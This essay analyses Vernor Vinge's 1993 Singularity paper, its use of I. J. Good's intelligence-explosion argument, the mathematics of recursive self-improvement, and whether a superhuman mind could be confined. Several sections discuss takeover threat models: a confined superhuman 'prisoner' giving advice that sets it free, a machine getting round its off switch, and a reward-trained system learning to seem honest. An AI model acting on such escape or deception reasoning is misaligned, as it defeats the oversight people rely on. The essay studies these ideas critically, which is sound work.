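The prequel would make sense with no zones at all. The 1999 mailing-list post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who found the prequel's lack of artificial intelligence believable because there might be limits to how complex software can get. He thought the failure to make much progress in physics was more arbitrary. A future without superhuman minds therefore needs only an ordinary obstacle that nobody overcomes. Vinge needed new physics in *A Fire Upon the Deep* because he wanted superhuman minds and independent human adventurers to share a galaxy for billions of years. His need to invent that physics shows how firmly he believed that the two could not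 normally coexist, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

He also told Gizmodo that in reality "we're all in the Slow Zone". He probably meant that real ships cannot travel faster than light. Taken literally, the remark would rule out the Singularity, which he had been predicting since 1982 and said in the same interview that he still expected.

Vinge said that the zones turned the Singularity into something in space instead of time. He compared it to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that has had plenty of time to produce them. The change weakens his original claim. People who live before a Singularity can't observe what comes after it, but people in the Beyond live next to the Transcend and have records of it going back billions of years. They still can't understand any particular Power, but they know that most Powers leave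 them alone, that civilisations near the top don't last long, and that a mind like the Blight is rare. Ravna can therefore judge the odds of danger without being able to predict what any one Power will do. Nobody on Earth has a record of even one superintelligence, so her fairly calm view of those odds doesn't apply to the real world.

We learn most about Vinge's beliefs from the parts of the novel that he repeated in his own voice. He argued in the NASA paper that people could not confine a superhuman mind, so the failed isolation at the laboratory probably reflects what he thought. According to the dates in his working notes, in June 1991, nearly two years before he gave the paper, he was revising the chapter in which Ravna explains that failure. The Blight's malice is much more likely to serve the plot. Vinge wanted a villain, and in one of his notes on the chapter he asks whether he had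 given too little indication of why a takeover would be "a Very Bad Thing".

Vinge changed the cause of the disaster as he wrote. He recalled that in the earliest draft, the Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He dropped this version because the part of the story about Ravna was weak, and giving her a job at Relay made the background easier to explain. Since he made the change for practical reasons, the role of greed in the published version does not show that he considered greed more dangerous than war.

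The opening doesn't show whether Vinge had read Good by then. The archive already contains a finished design for a superhuman mind, so the plot doesn't require the central step in Good's argument, in which a machine designs a more intelligent one.

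## What did the 1993 paper quote from Good, and what did it leave out?

Vinge quoted two passages from opposite ends of Good's chapter, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He left out Good's opening line on human survival, his remarks about science fiction and his forecast that society would change in an unimaginable way. Leaving out the opening line hides the biggest disagreement between the two men, and leaving out the remarks and the forecast makes Good seem further from Vinge's thinking than he was.

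### The symposium

Vinge gave the paper at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute ran in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA published the proceedings as *Vision-21* (1993), conference publication CP-10129. In the introduction, Marc Millis of Lewis explained that Vision-21 was a volunteer group at the centre that encouraged people to explore technologies that did not exist yet. He wrote that engineers usually refine what they already know, but that nobody invented the steamship by mastering sails and rigging.

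Millis drew the progress of a technology as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off until something different replaces the technology. This matters for the weak step in Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion could continue past the limits of any one design only if the machines kept finding new designs before the gains from the old ones ran out.

The organisers wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Besides Vinge, they invited Hans Moravec, who had worked on space tethers as well as robots; Carol Stoker, who studied Mars and remote-controlled vehicles; and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality. Most of the contributed papers were about spaceflight or computing, though one proposed a survey of the whole Milky Way.

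According to its catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) was meant to encourage thinking about the science needed for exploring space "over the next thousand years". Vinge told the audience there that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

On 11 November 1992, *Announcement and CFP: Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992) already listed Vinge as a featured speaker. NASA must have approached him that year, and he had at least four and a half months to look for precursors. By the end of December, when Chen (1992) posted a revised list in *Vision 21 Symposium*, Krueger had joined and an IBM expert on fractals had dropped out. Both announcements described Vinge as a mathematician and science fiction writer, and named *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

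People at Vinge's discussion session on the first day were more interested in intelligence amplification than in Good's machine. The notes NASA printed cover a sculptor's use of computers, access to the Internet, and the risk of a split between people with information and people without it. They record no discussion of an intelligence explosion or how to control one.

### The quotation line by line

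The first passage comes from page 33 of Good's chapter and the second from his conclusions, which start on page 78. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge set one after the other:

| Good's text | What Vinge did with it |
|---|---|
| Human survival depends on building the machine early (page 31) | Left it out |
| Definition of the ultraintelligent machine (page 33) | Quoted it in full |
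| Such a machine designs better ones, and an intelligence explosion follows | Quoted it, without Good's three references |
| It is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile | Quoted it in full |
| People seldom make this point outside science fiction | Replaced it with an ellipsis |
| Science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously | Replaced it with the same ellipsis |
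| The machine will probably come within the century and be the last invention people need make (conclusions) | Quoted it |
| The reason: "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'" | Cut it, with no mark |
| Society will change in an unimaginable way | Cut it, with no mark |

The ellipsis between the two passages is on its own line in Vinge's web copy. It is missing from the digitised text of the proceedings, so the passages look like consecutive paragraphs there. The scanning software probably missed it, since it also lost a dot from another ellipsis on the same page.

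Putting the forecast straight after the docility clause makes Good sound confident that the machine would be docile. He gave better than even odds that somebody would build the machine by 2000 and that it would also be the last invention people need make. A reader who has just read the docility clause will assume that the second part requires a docile machine. If Good gave the machine a 70 percent chance of being built, for example, he would have had to think it more than 71 percent likely to be docile for the combined probability to exceed one half.

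Good's full sentence doesn't support that reading. Good goes on to give the intelligence explosion as the reason the machine will be the last invention, and he doesn't mention docility there. Vinge put a full stop where Good has a comma, so his readers can't tell that Good had left his own condition out of the forecast.

The 1993 paper left out the next sentence in Good's conclusions, about unimaginable change, which is the closest he came in the chapter to Vinge's main claim. Without that sentence, Good appears to have thought only about how the machine would come about and what it would do for people.

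Without the opening line, the docility clause sounds like a warning from someone who might prefer that nobody built the machine. In the chapter, it comes two pages after Good says that people will not survive without one, so it is a condition on something he thought they urgently needed. Vinge did not misquote Good, since his extract starts later, but his readers could not have guessed from it that Good saw the machine as a way to save people.

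### What the ellipsis covers

Good discussed objections and consequences just below the quoted paragraph. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical in itself, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could get ultraintelligence for twice the price.

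Vinge wrote that once people could create a machine equal to themselves, there was "little doubt" that they could soon create a more intelligent one, but he gave no reason at that point. Good's reason would have been useful there. It is only a guess about costs, but it shows what the claim depends on. If the cost rose a thousandfold for each small gain in intelligence, a human-level machine might stay the best anyone could afford for a long time.

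Good then took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale. He thought it would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but that the human race might also "become redundant".

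Vinge wrote directly after the quotation that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. That criticism is still fair, since Good mentioned human redundancy in half a sentence and moved on to whether machines could feel pain. But anyone who knew only the quotation would conclude that Good had never thought of redundancy.

### Von Neumann, Good and the science fiction writers

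Vinge placed the quotation from Good in a short history of the idea that starts with von Neumann in the 1950s. His source for von Neumann's view was Ulam's 1958 tribute, which recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

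Vinge commented that von Neumann even used the term "singularity". Strictly, the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, so the word could have been Ulam's own.

Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The function e<sup>1/z</sup> has one at zero. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, shrinks towards zero as z approaches through the negative numbers, and circles zero at a constant distance as z approaches along the imaginary axis. So someone who knows only that z is close to zero knows almost nothing about the function's value. That makes an essential singularity a better image for a future nobody can predict than a curve that shoots upwards. But Ulam was reporting a conversation from memory, and "essential" may have meant no more than "fundamental".

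Ulam's sentence does not mention a mind greater than a human one as a cause, so Vinge concluded that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". This is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but it may not reflect von Neumann's wider thinking, given his 1949 lecture on automata. Ulam does not connect the sentence to von Neumann's ideas about automata.

Vinge called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He referred readers to *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted an end to progress.

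Later in the paper, Vinge explained how progress might end. Better hardware requires more complicated design work. If nobody can automate that work, designers eventually can't keep up, and computer performance levels off. People would then have some very powerful machines that never "wake up". They would probably think of it as a golden age, but progress would be over. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

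On this view, ordinary progress can't accelerate indefinitely because people have to understand and direct it, and their minds stay the same. A greater mind removes that limit. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans, who can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected machines to run such trials much faster still. He needed Good's argument because von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, described a break in history but gave no mechanism that could carry progress past human limits. Good supplied one, a machine that designs better machines.

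Ordinary progress has overturned people's models of the future before, without requiring anyone to become more intelligent. A farmer in 1700, for example, could not have predicted an industrial city. Vinge would presumably reply to this objection that someone could have explained the city to the farmer, as one could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain. If so, his Singularity requires superhuman intelligence because he had in mind a future that people could not understand even when they saw it. Von Neumann's singularity, in Ulam's version, requires only that the old way of life end.

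After Good, Vinge wrote, recognition of the "cataclysm" spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and science fiction writers perhaps felt the first concrete impact. He cited four works:

- his own story "Bookworm, Run!"
- Hannes Alfvén's novel *The End of Man?*
- his own Omni essay
- Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), which he cited elsewhere in the paper for its picture of the major changes happening within hours

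The word "spread" suggests that writers picked up the idea from earlier thinkers such as Good, but Vinge offered no evidence of this for any of the four works, and he had written "Bookworm, Run!" before Good's chapter appeared.

In Vinge's account, scientists and mathematicians saw the change first and novelists ran into it afterwards. The two sentences he replaced with an ellipsis conflict with that order, because in them Good credited science fiction writers with already making the point. The dates support Good's order, at least for machines that could design their successors, since he knew of a story on that theme when he wrote the chapter.

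### Three versions of the paper

The proceedings and Vinge's web copy of the symposium text both have "any any man" in the first sentence of the quotation, with the second "any" at the start of a new line. That is an easy mistake to make when typing out a passage, and it shows that the two copies come from the same text.

The second version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* appeared that winter in Whole Earth Review, issue 81, pages 88 to 95. It is shorter and has the heading "Technological Singularity". It corrects the misprint and joins the two passages from Good in one paragraph, separated only by an ellipsis, so they look even more like one continuous statement.

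The magazine text also has less about Good outside the quotation. In the symposium paper, Vinge described Drexler's idea of a safely confined superhuman machine as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". This was a little unfair to Good, whose docility clause Vinge had quoted two pages earlier. The magazine text omits this description and the passage that introduced the Meta-Golden Rule.

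The third version is in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), edited by Max More and Natasha Vita-More, and includes comments that Vinge wrote in 2003. The anthology credits the symposium, but the text mostly follows the magazine. This version restores the introduction of the Meta-Golden Rule, in a shorter form and still without a source.

This version also marks one of the silent cuts, with a note in square brackets after "left far behind" that Good "cites three of his earlier papers". Good's reference list confirms this, though "papers" is a loose description. Number 22 is his 1951 review of Hartree's book, number 34 is the IBM report of 1959, and number 44 is the essay in *The Scientist Speculates*. The note gives no titles or dates, so readers could not tell that two of the three came from the 1950s. Vinge still wrote that recognition of what superhuman intelligence might mean came in the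 1960s, although Good had written about human extinction in the 1959 report.

In an added endnote, Vinge wrote that he "took a close look" at Good's paper while preparing the annotations and found it even more insightful than the passage he had quoted. He was struck that Good had expected a close partnership between people and machines as an interim step, suggested that they play chess together, and proposed shuffling the pieces at the start of the game.

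In the same section of his chapter as the paragraph Vinge quoted in 1993, Good wrote that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, men and machines working closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. Vinge presented this idea, intelligence amplification, at the symposium as an alternative to artificial intelligence. He also recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, without mentioning Good. Vinge credited others generously elsewhere in the paper, so he had most likely not read those pages of Good's chapter, or had forgotten them.

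Vinge may have read the start of the chapter and its conclusions and skipped the technical middle. Or he may have copied both passages from someone else who quoted them. Either would explain how he quoted Good exactly yet was surprised ten years later by what came just after the quotation.

In his 1993 list, Vinge asked readers to help him find the source of the Meta-Golden Rule, and those pages also contained a clue to it. Good joked there that some whales might be ultraintelligent and cited "The Human Preserve", one of the articles most likely to contain the rule. Vinge did not follow up the reference after his close look in 2003 either, so his missing it in 1993 is weaker evidence of how much he had read than the chess teams are.

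## Why did "the last invention" become "the end of the human era"?

Vinge accepted Good's intelligence explosion and rejected the docility clause. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Good had hoped that the same development would let the human race survive indefinitely. Both men thought machines would leave people far behind, but they drew different conclusions from it:

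| Question | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes superhumanly intelligent? | A machine | A machine, a network, a person working through a computer, or a biologically improved person |
| What happens next? | It designs better machines | The same, on ever shorter timescales |
| Who is in charge? | People, provided that the machine is docile | Not people |
| Should or could anyone stop it? | No, people need it soon | No, because competition is too strong |
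| How might it end badly? | The human race becomes redundant | Extinction, or servitude for human-like minds |
| How might it end well? | People survive, with help from the machines | People become their own successors |

### Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

Vinge began his case against the docility clause by comparing people with animals. Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees don't have people as their tools, he argued, and people would not have Good's machine as theirs. The comparison shows how much power a large gap in intelligence can give the cleverer side. Rabbits can't make people do anything, and they have no say when people build a road through their warren.

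Rabbits did not make people or choose what people would want, but the builders of a machine might be able to choose its aims, which weakens Vinge's analogy. Good relied on this possibility in 1959, when he proposed giving the machines the aim of serving people. In the same lecture, he drew the same contrast to explain why an artificial brain might not take very long to develop, calling natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and saying that people could control artificial selection intelligently.

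Human parents are a better test than rabbits. A baby is far less intelligent than its parents, yet they get up at night to feed it because they want it to thrive. So who works for whom depends on what the more intelligent side wants, as well as on the gap in intelligence. This only partly supports Good, because the parents decide what is good for the baby and the baby can't dismiss them. A machine that cared for people in this way would keep them alive and well without being their tool.

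In 1959 Good asked that the machine serve people, and in 1965 that people be able to control it. A machine far more intelligent than people could still serve them if its builders got its aims right. Controlling it would be harder, because people would have to give orders about things they didn't understand. Vinge's analogy is therefore fairly good evidence that people would lose control, but poor evidence that they would come to harm.

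Good seems to have taken control for granted in small ways too. One of the ethical problems he listed in his 1965 chapter was whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. This suggests that he expected somebody to be able to do it.

Giving a machine its aims may also be harder than it sounds. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would be like teaching a child. But a child rewarded for honest answers may become honest or may just learn which answers earn a reward, and the teacher may not be able to tell which has happened from the answers alone.

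The aim would also have to last. In 1959 Good said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. It can then improve the way it improves its procedures, and so on. The aim stays fixed only because Good defined learning that way. In an intelligence explosion, each machine has to pass the aim on to the next. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of doing this correctly, the aim would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations. The real odds could be much better, since a machine whose aim was to serve people would have good reason to check its successors and would be better at it than we are.

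Vinge raised one of the best objections to his own analogy. Later in the paper, he wrote that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". If so, a designed mind need not treat people as people treat rabbits, because that behaviour is partly a product of human evolution.

### Was Vinge fair to Good?

Vinge's complaint that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences is fair to the 1965 chapter, but not to Good's work as a whole. Good had already mentioned human extermination in 1959. The 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes covers two possibilities at least as disturbing as anything in Vinge's paper: the machine that gets round its off switch, and the world of machines left after people die out.

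Good treated the loss of control as a danger that people might avoid by giving the machines the right aim or monitoring their "motivation". Vinge thought that anything much more intelligent than people would be out of their control from the start, whatever precautions they took.

### Four routes

Good's argument is about a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

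- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge gave the number of routes as another reason for confidence that the Singularity would happen. This is a good reason only if the routes can fail independently. Four independent routes with a 30 percent chance each would give a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But Vinge said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only two routes, and the chance would fall to 51 percent.

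Vinge gave most space to intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building on the abilities people have ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then building machines that are the same. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

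The details make amplification look harder. Vinge thought a direct link to the brain might be feasible at a low data rate, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes precisely, and adding such a link alongside the brain's existing pathways would be far harder. He suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. The projects that people could start at once, such as better software for group work, would make them more effective but not incomprehensible to others.

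Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge made the point himself in the magazine version that winter, writing that people's evolutionary past leads them to see competition as deadly, even in a modern world where the losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. Amplifying everybody at once would avoid an elite, but he wrote that an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind can also look like a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

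These worries are reasonable, but they don't show that amplification is more dangerous than AI. People at least know roughly what human motives are like, while a mind built from scratch could be much kinder than a person or much worse. By 2008 Vinge was more hopeful. He told Orban that people who grew smarter along with their machines would probably be "more benign than most elite factions in the past", though he still found the prospect unsettling.

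### What would be left for people?

Vinge thought the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad" and that people might die out. He also borrowed Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Vinge thought servitude might be more frightening than extinction. A Post-Human world would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded about their task that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing left to a human being. Good's question about whether a machine could feel pain would apply to them.

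Servitude of this kind seems less likely than extinction. A superhuman designer could presumably make parts with nothing human about them, just as engineers replaced horses with engines. Human-like minds would survive as components only if they did the job efficiently, and Vinge did not explain why they would.

Vinge's best outcome also ends the human era. People become their own successors and treat kindly those who choose to stay as they are. The successors might even give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The docility of Good's machine thus becomes an illusion in Vinge's paper, one the successors could presumably end whenever they liked.

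People who did change could live as long as the universe, but Vinge doubted they would stay the same people. A mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. One that kept growing might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. Superhuman minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves, making it unclear where one ended and another began. Vinge thought the new era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". So he believed the human era would end even if nobody died and everything went well.

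### The step they share

Good offered no timetable for his explosion. Vinge expected even more intelligent minds to follow the first on a "still-shorter time scale", and supported this by comparing thought with natural selection. In 2008 he used the same comparison to argue that the whole change might be over in hours. He told Orban that even Stone Age people must have seemed incredibly fast to the animals around them, because they could learn a new way to hunt while other species had to evolve one. He also mentioned the Slammer computer worm, which he recalled had reached nearly all its accessible targets worldwide within about 20 minutes.

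These examples show that a new way of solving problems can be much faster than the old one, but not that each new generation of machines will find another such improvement. Slammer spread by copying itself, which is much easier than designing something better. Speed alone may not be enough to design something better. In the 1993 paper, Vinge expected machines to run the same kind of mental trials as people at much higher speed, although he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran very fast for a thousand years.

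In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that this AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third, which he called the "amplification premise", is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers supported the third premise with Good's reasoning, which he quoted without the docility clause. This premise has the same weak point as step 3 of Good's argument, which is that the gains may shrink too quickly.

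Chalmers imagined machines that each need two years of their own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. To an outside observer, the first design takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on. Each design takes half as long as the one before, so if the total time is *S*, the designs after the first take *S*/2. Then *S* = 2 + *S*/2, which gives *S* = 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

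Now suppose that the designs take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years. Each is still quicker than the last, but the total time has no limit. The third and fourth designs together take more than a year. So do the next four, since each takes at least a quarter of a year, and the eight after that, since each takes at least an eighth. Every further group, twice as large as the one before, also adds more than a year.

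| Generations completed | Design times halve | Design times are 2/*n* years | Every design takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 6 years |
| 10 | just under 4 years | 5.9 years | 20 years |
| 100 | just under 4 years | 10.4 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | just under 4 years | 15 years | 2,000 years |

In both of the first two series, the first design takes two years and the second takes one. Someone who had seen only those two designs could not tell which series they were in. The third design would take six months in one series and eight months in the other, a difference that an ordinary delay could easily hide.

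The series with no limit is not much more reassuring than the other, because it still produces a hundred generations in about ten years. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth scores nearly 14,000 times as high as the machine that started the process, though such a score may not mean much. Avoiding this kind of explosion would require the design times to stop shrinking or the gains in each generation to dwindle.

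Neither Good nor Vinge showed which of these patterns to expect. Vinge's phrase about ever shorter timescales fits the first two series equally well. He said there seemed to be no reason why progress would not continue this way, but each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Chalmers added that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, though he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

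### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a group led by the economist Tom Cunningham examined this step using data from current AI. They quoted Good's sentence with "unquestionably" in it and replied that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or another part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

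They worked with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent while the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. If further improvements then come more than 1 percent faster, growth accelerates. If they come exactly 1 percent faster, growth is steady and exponential, and if less than 1 percent, it slows. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the speedup is well below 1 percent. AI might do better because a more efficient algorithm produces a more capable AI, which can help find the next algorithm.

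To estimate the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

1. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.
2. A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. This gives a factor of 6.5.
3. The last number is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

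Progress accelerates by itself only if the product exceeds 1, so the missing number must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

For a rough comparison, the researchers used a survey in which staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. That is well short of 15 percent, and the researchers thought the staff had probably overestimated the benefit.

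But they also thought the benefit per point was rising, so an average over the whole period may understate today's benefit. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The calculation does not refute Good, because it is about systems that work alongside human researchers, while he started with a machine that far surpasses all of them. The bottlenecks are more relevant to his argument, because they could slow down even a superhuman designer. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". New algorithms may also need large experiments, and a cleverer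 machine does not automatically get more computers to run them on.

They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, so only the series with halving design times is an explosion. The 2/*n* series is a self-sustaining acceleration, provided that each generation improves by the same percentage. Good's argument required only that machines leave human intelligence far behind, so a growth spurt that achieved this before stalling could be enough for him and for Vinge.

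### How there might be no Singularity

In the 1993 paper, Vinge conceded that people might never see a Singularity if either of two critics, the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, was right. Penrose argues that no computer program can reproduce human thought, and Searle argues that a program could behave intelligently without having a mind.

Vinge conceded too much, especially to Searle. A machine that designs better machines has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He answers Penrose by pointing out that Penrose still thinks the brain is a mechanical system that uses certain quantum processes, so engineers might be able to build a machine that uses them too. Penrose's argument is also weak against intelligence amplification, which starts with a human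 brain.

Hardware was a more practical obstacle. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, some participants thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed. If so, computers might be as much as ten billion times too weak.

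Even this last estimate would only have delayed the Singularity. In 1978 Moravec had assumed that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. If computing power grew at the same rate, a thousandfold increase would take 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase would take 50. With the larger increase, computers would match the brain in about 2042, about 12 years after Vinge's latest date of 2030.

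The hardware route would fail to bring about the Singularity only if progress stopped, as in Stent's golden age. If that were going to happen, Vinge expected hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s, but it did not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though some of that growth comes from bigger budgets.

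### Could anyone prevent it?

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. As an example, he quoted the law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against building a machine in the form of a human mind. Cade had made a similar argument about rival nations in 1966.

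This competitive argument works well for any advance that leaves its owners in control. A country that refuses a better weapon or a more productive factory falls behind its rivals. The argument is weaker for the final step, because Vinge had said, in his comparison with rabbits, that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. If he was right, the first country to build one might gain nothing from it, and a government that understood this would want every country, including its own, to stop.

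Vinge's possible answer was that nobody would recognise the final step. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If every step looks like one more useful improvement, competition could bring about the Singularity without anybody choosing it. Some governments might also believe, as Good hoped, that they could keep the machine docile, and one such government might be enough to keep the race going, even if it was mistaken.

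Chalmers was more cautious than Vinge. He claimed only that superintelligence would come if there were no "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of desire to build it, or active prevention. He thought nothing internal to artificial intelligence could rule these out. That seems right, since whether governments can enforce a ban is a political question.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They think political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. But a company that cancels a data centre in one place can often build it elsewhere, as Vinge would have expected.

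Vinge was slightly less absolute in 2008, when he told Orban that successful suppression was "almost always impossible". He also had a separate objection, which would apply even to a ban that slowed the technology down. He thought attempts to suppress a technology usually leave it to elites or the military, and leave the planning to self-appointed experts who are "often self-selected for incompetence". He preferred to rely on the knowledge and goodwill of the hundreds of millions of people on the Internet.

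In 1993 Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he believed people could still influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that "the right guiding nudge" might not be clear. Good's early advice to lengthen the transition by simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was one candidate for that nudge.

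## Why did Vinge think a superhuman intelligence could not be confined, and was he right?

Vinge thought that people who consulted a confined superhuman mind would eventually follow advice that set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would leave it too weak to compete with machines without them. He was right that nobody can use a perfectly sealed machine. But he didn't show that confinement must fail, and his argument is much weaker for early or narrow systems than for the minds that worried him most.

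### Drexler's case for confinement

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) argued that people could confine superhuman systems with rules or physical barriers and check their results before using them. According to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence would arrive in the near future and threaten the human status quo.

The "dose of caution" that Vinge saw in this version of Good's machine lies in the order of events. Good's builders have to trust the machine before it tells them how to control it, whereas Drexler's put up barriers first and act on a result only after somebody has examined it. If the checking works, it removes the circularity in the docility clause, because builders who can check the machine's results don't need to know whether it is docile.

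In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had outlined a physical version of this for molecular machines, a "sealed assembler lab" whose wall would let researchers experiment freely. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book on nanotechnology, explains that a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device is like kilometres of wall around a person. A centimetre is 10,000 microns, so a proportional wall around someone two metres tall would be 20 kilometres thick.

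A wall like that is a good defence against a tiny device, which can't do any harm outside without getting through it. But people want answers from a superhuman mind, and they have to let an answer out before they can use it, however thick the wall is. We therefore learn little from the lab about whether people could safely use such a mind.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had "little doubt" that over a period of years, in the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free.

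At this ratio, a year inside, or about 31.6 million seconds, takes about 32 seconds outside. If the jailer takes eight hours to answer a question, the prisoner has more than 900 years to prepare for the reply.

The million was only an example. A lower figure appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, which suggests that superintelligent machines would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. The two ratios compare as follows:

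| Time outside | Time inside at 1,000,000 to 1 | Time inside at 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 27 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,500 years | 575 years |

Even at the lower ratio, the prisoner has plenty of time to think, but thinking faster doesn't get it more messages. If the jailers write once a day, it gets seven letters per week of their time, whether the wait between letters feels like 27 years or 2,700.

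Vinge's "period of years" is the time the prisoner needs to think of the advice. The prisoner would wait much longer for people to act on it. Five years for the prisoner are 2 minutes and 38 seconds for the jailers, which is barely enough time to read a page. If the jailers take a month to carry out the advice, the prisoner waits about 80,000 years.

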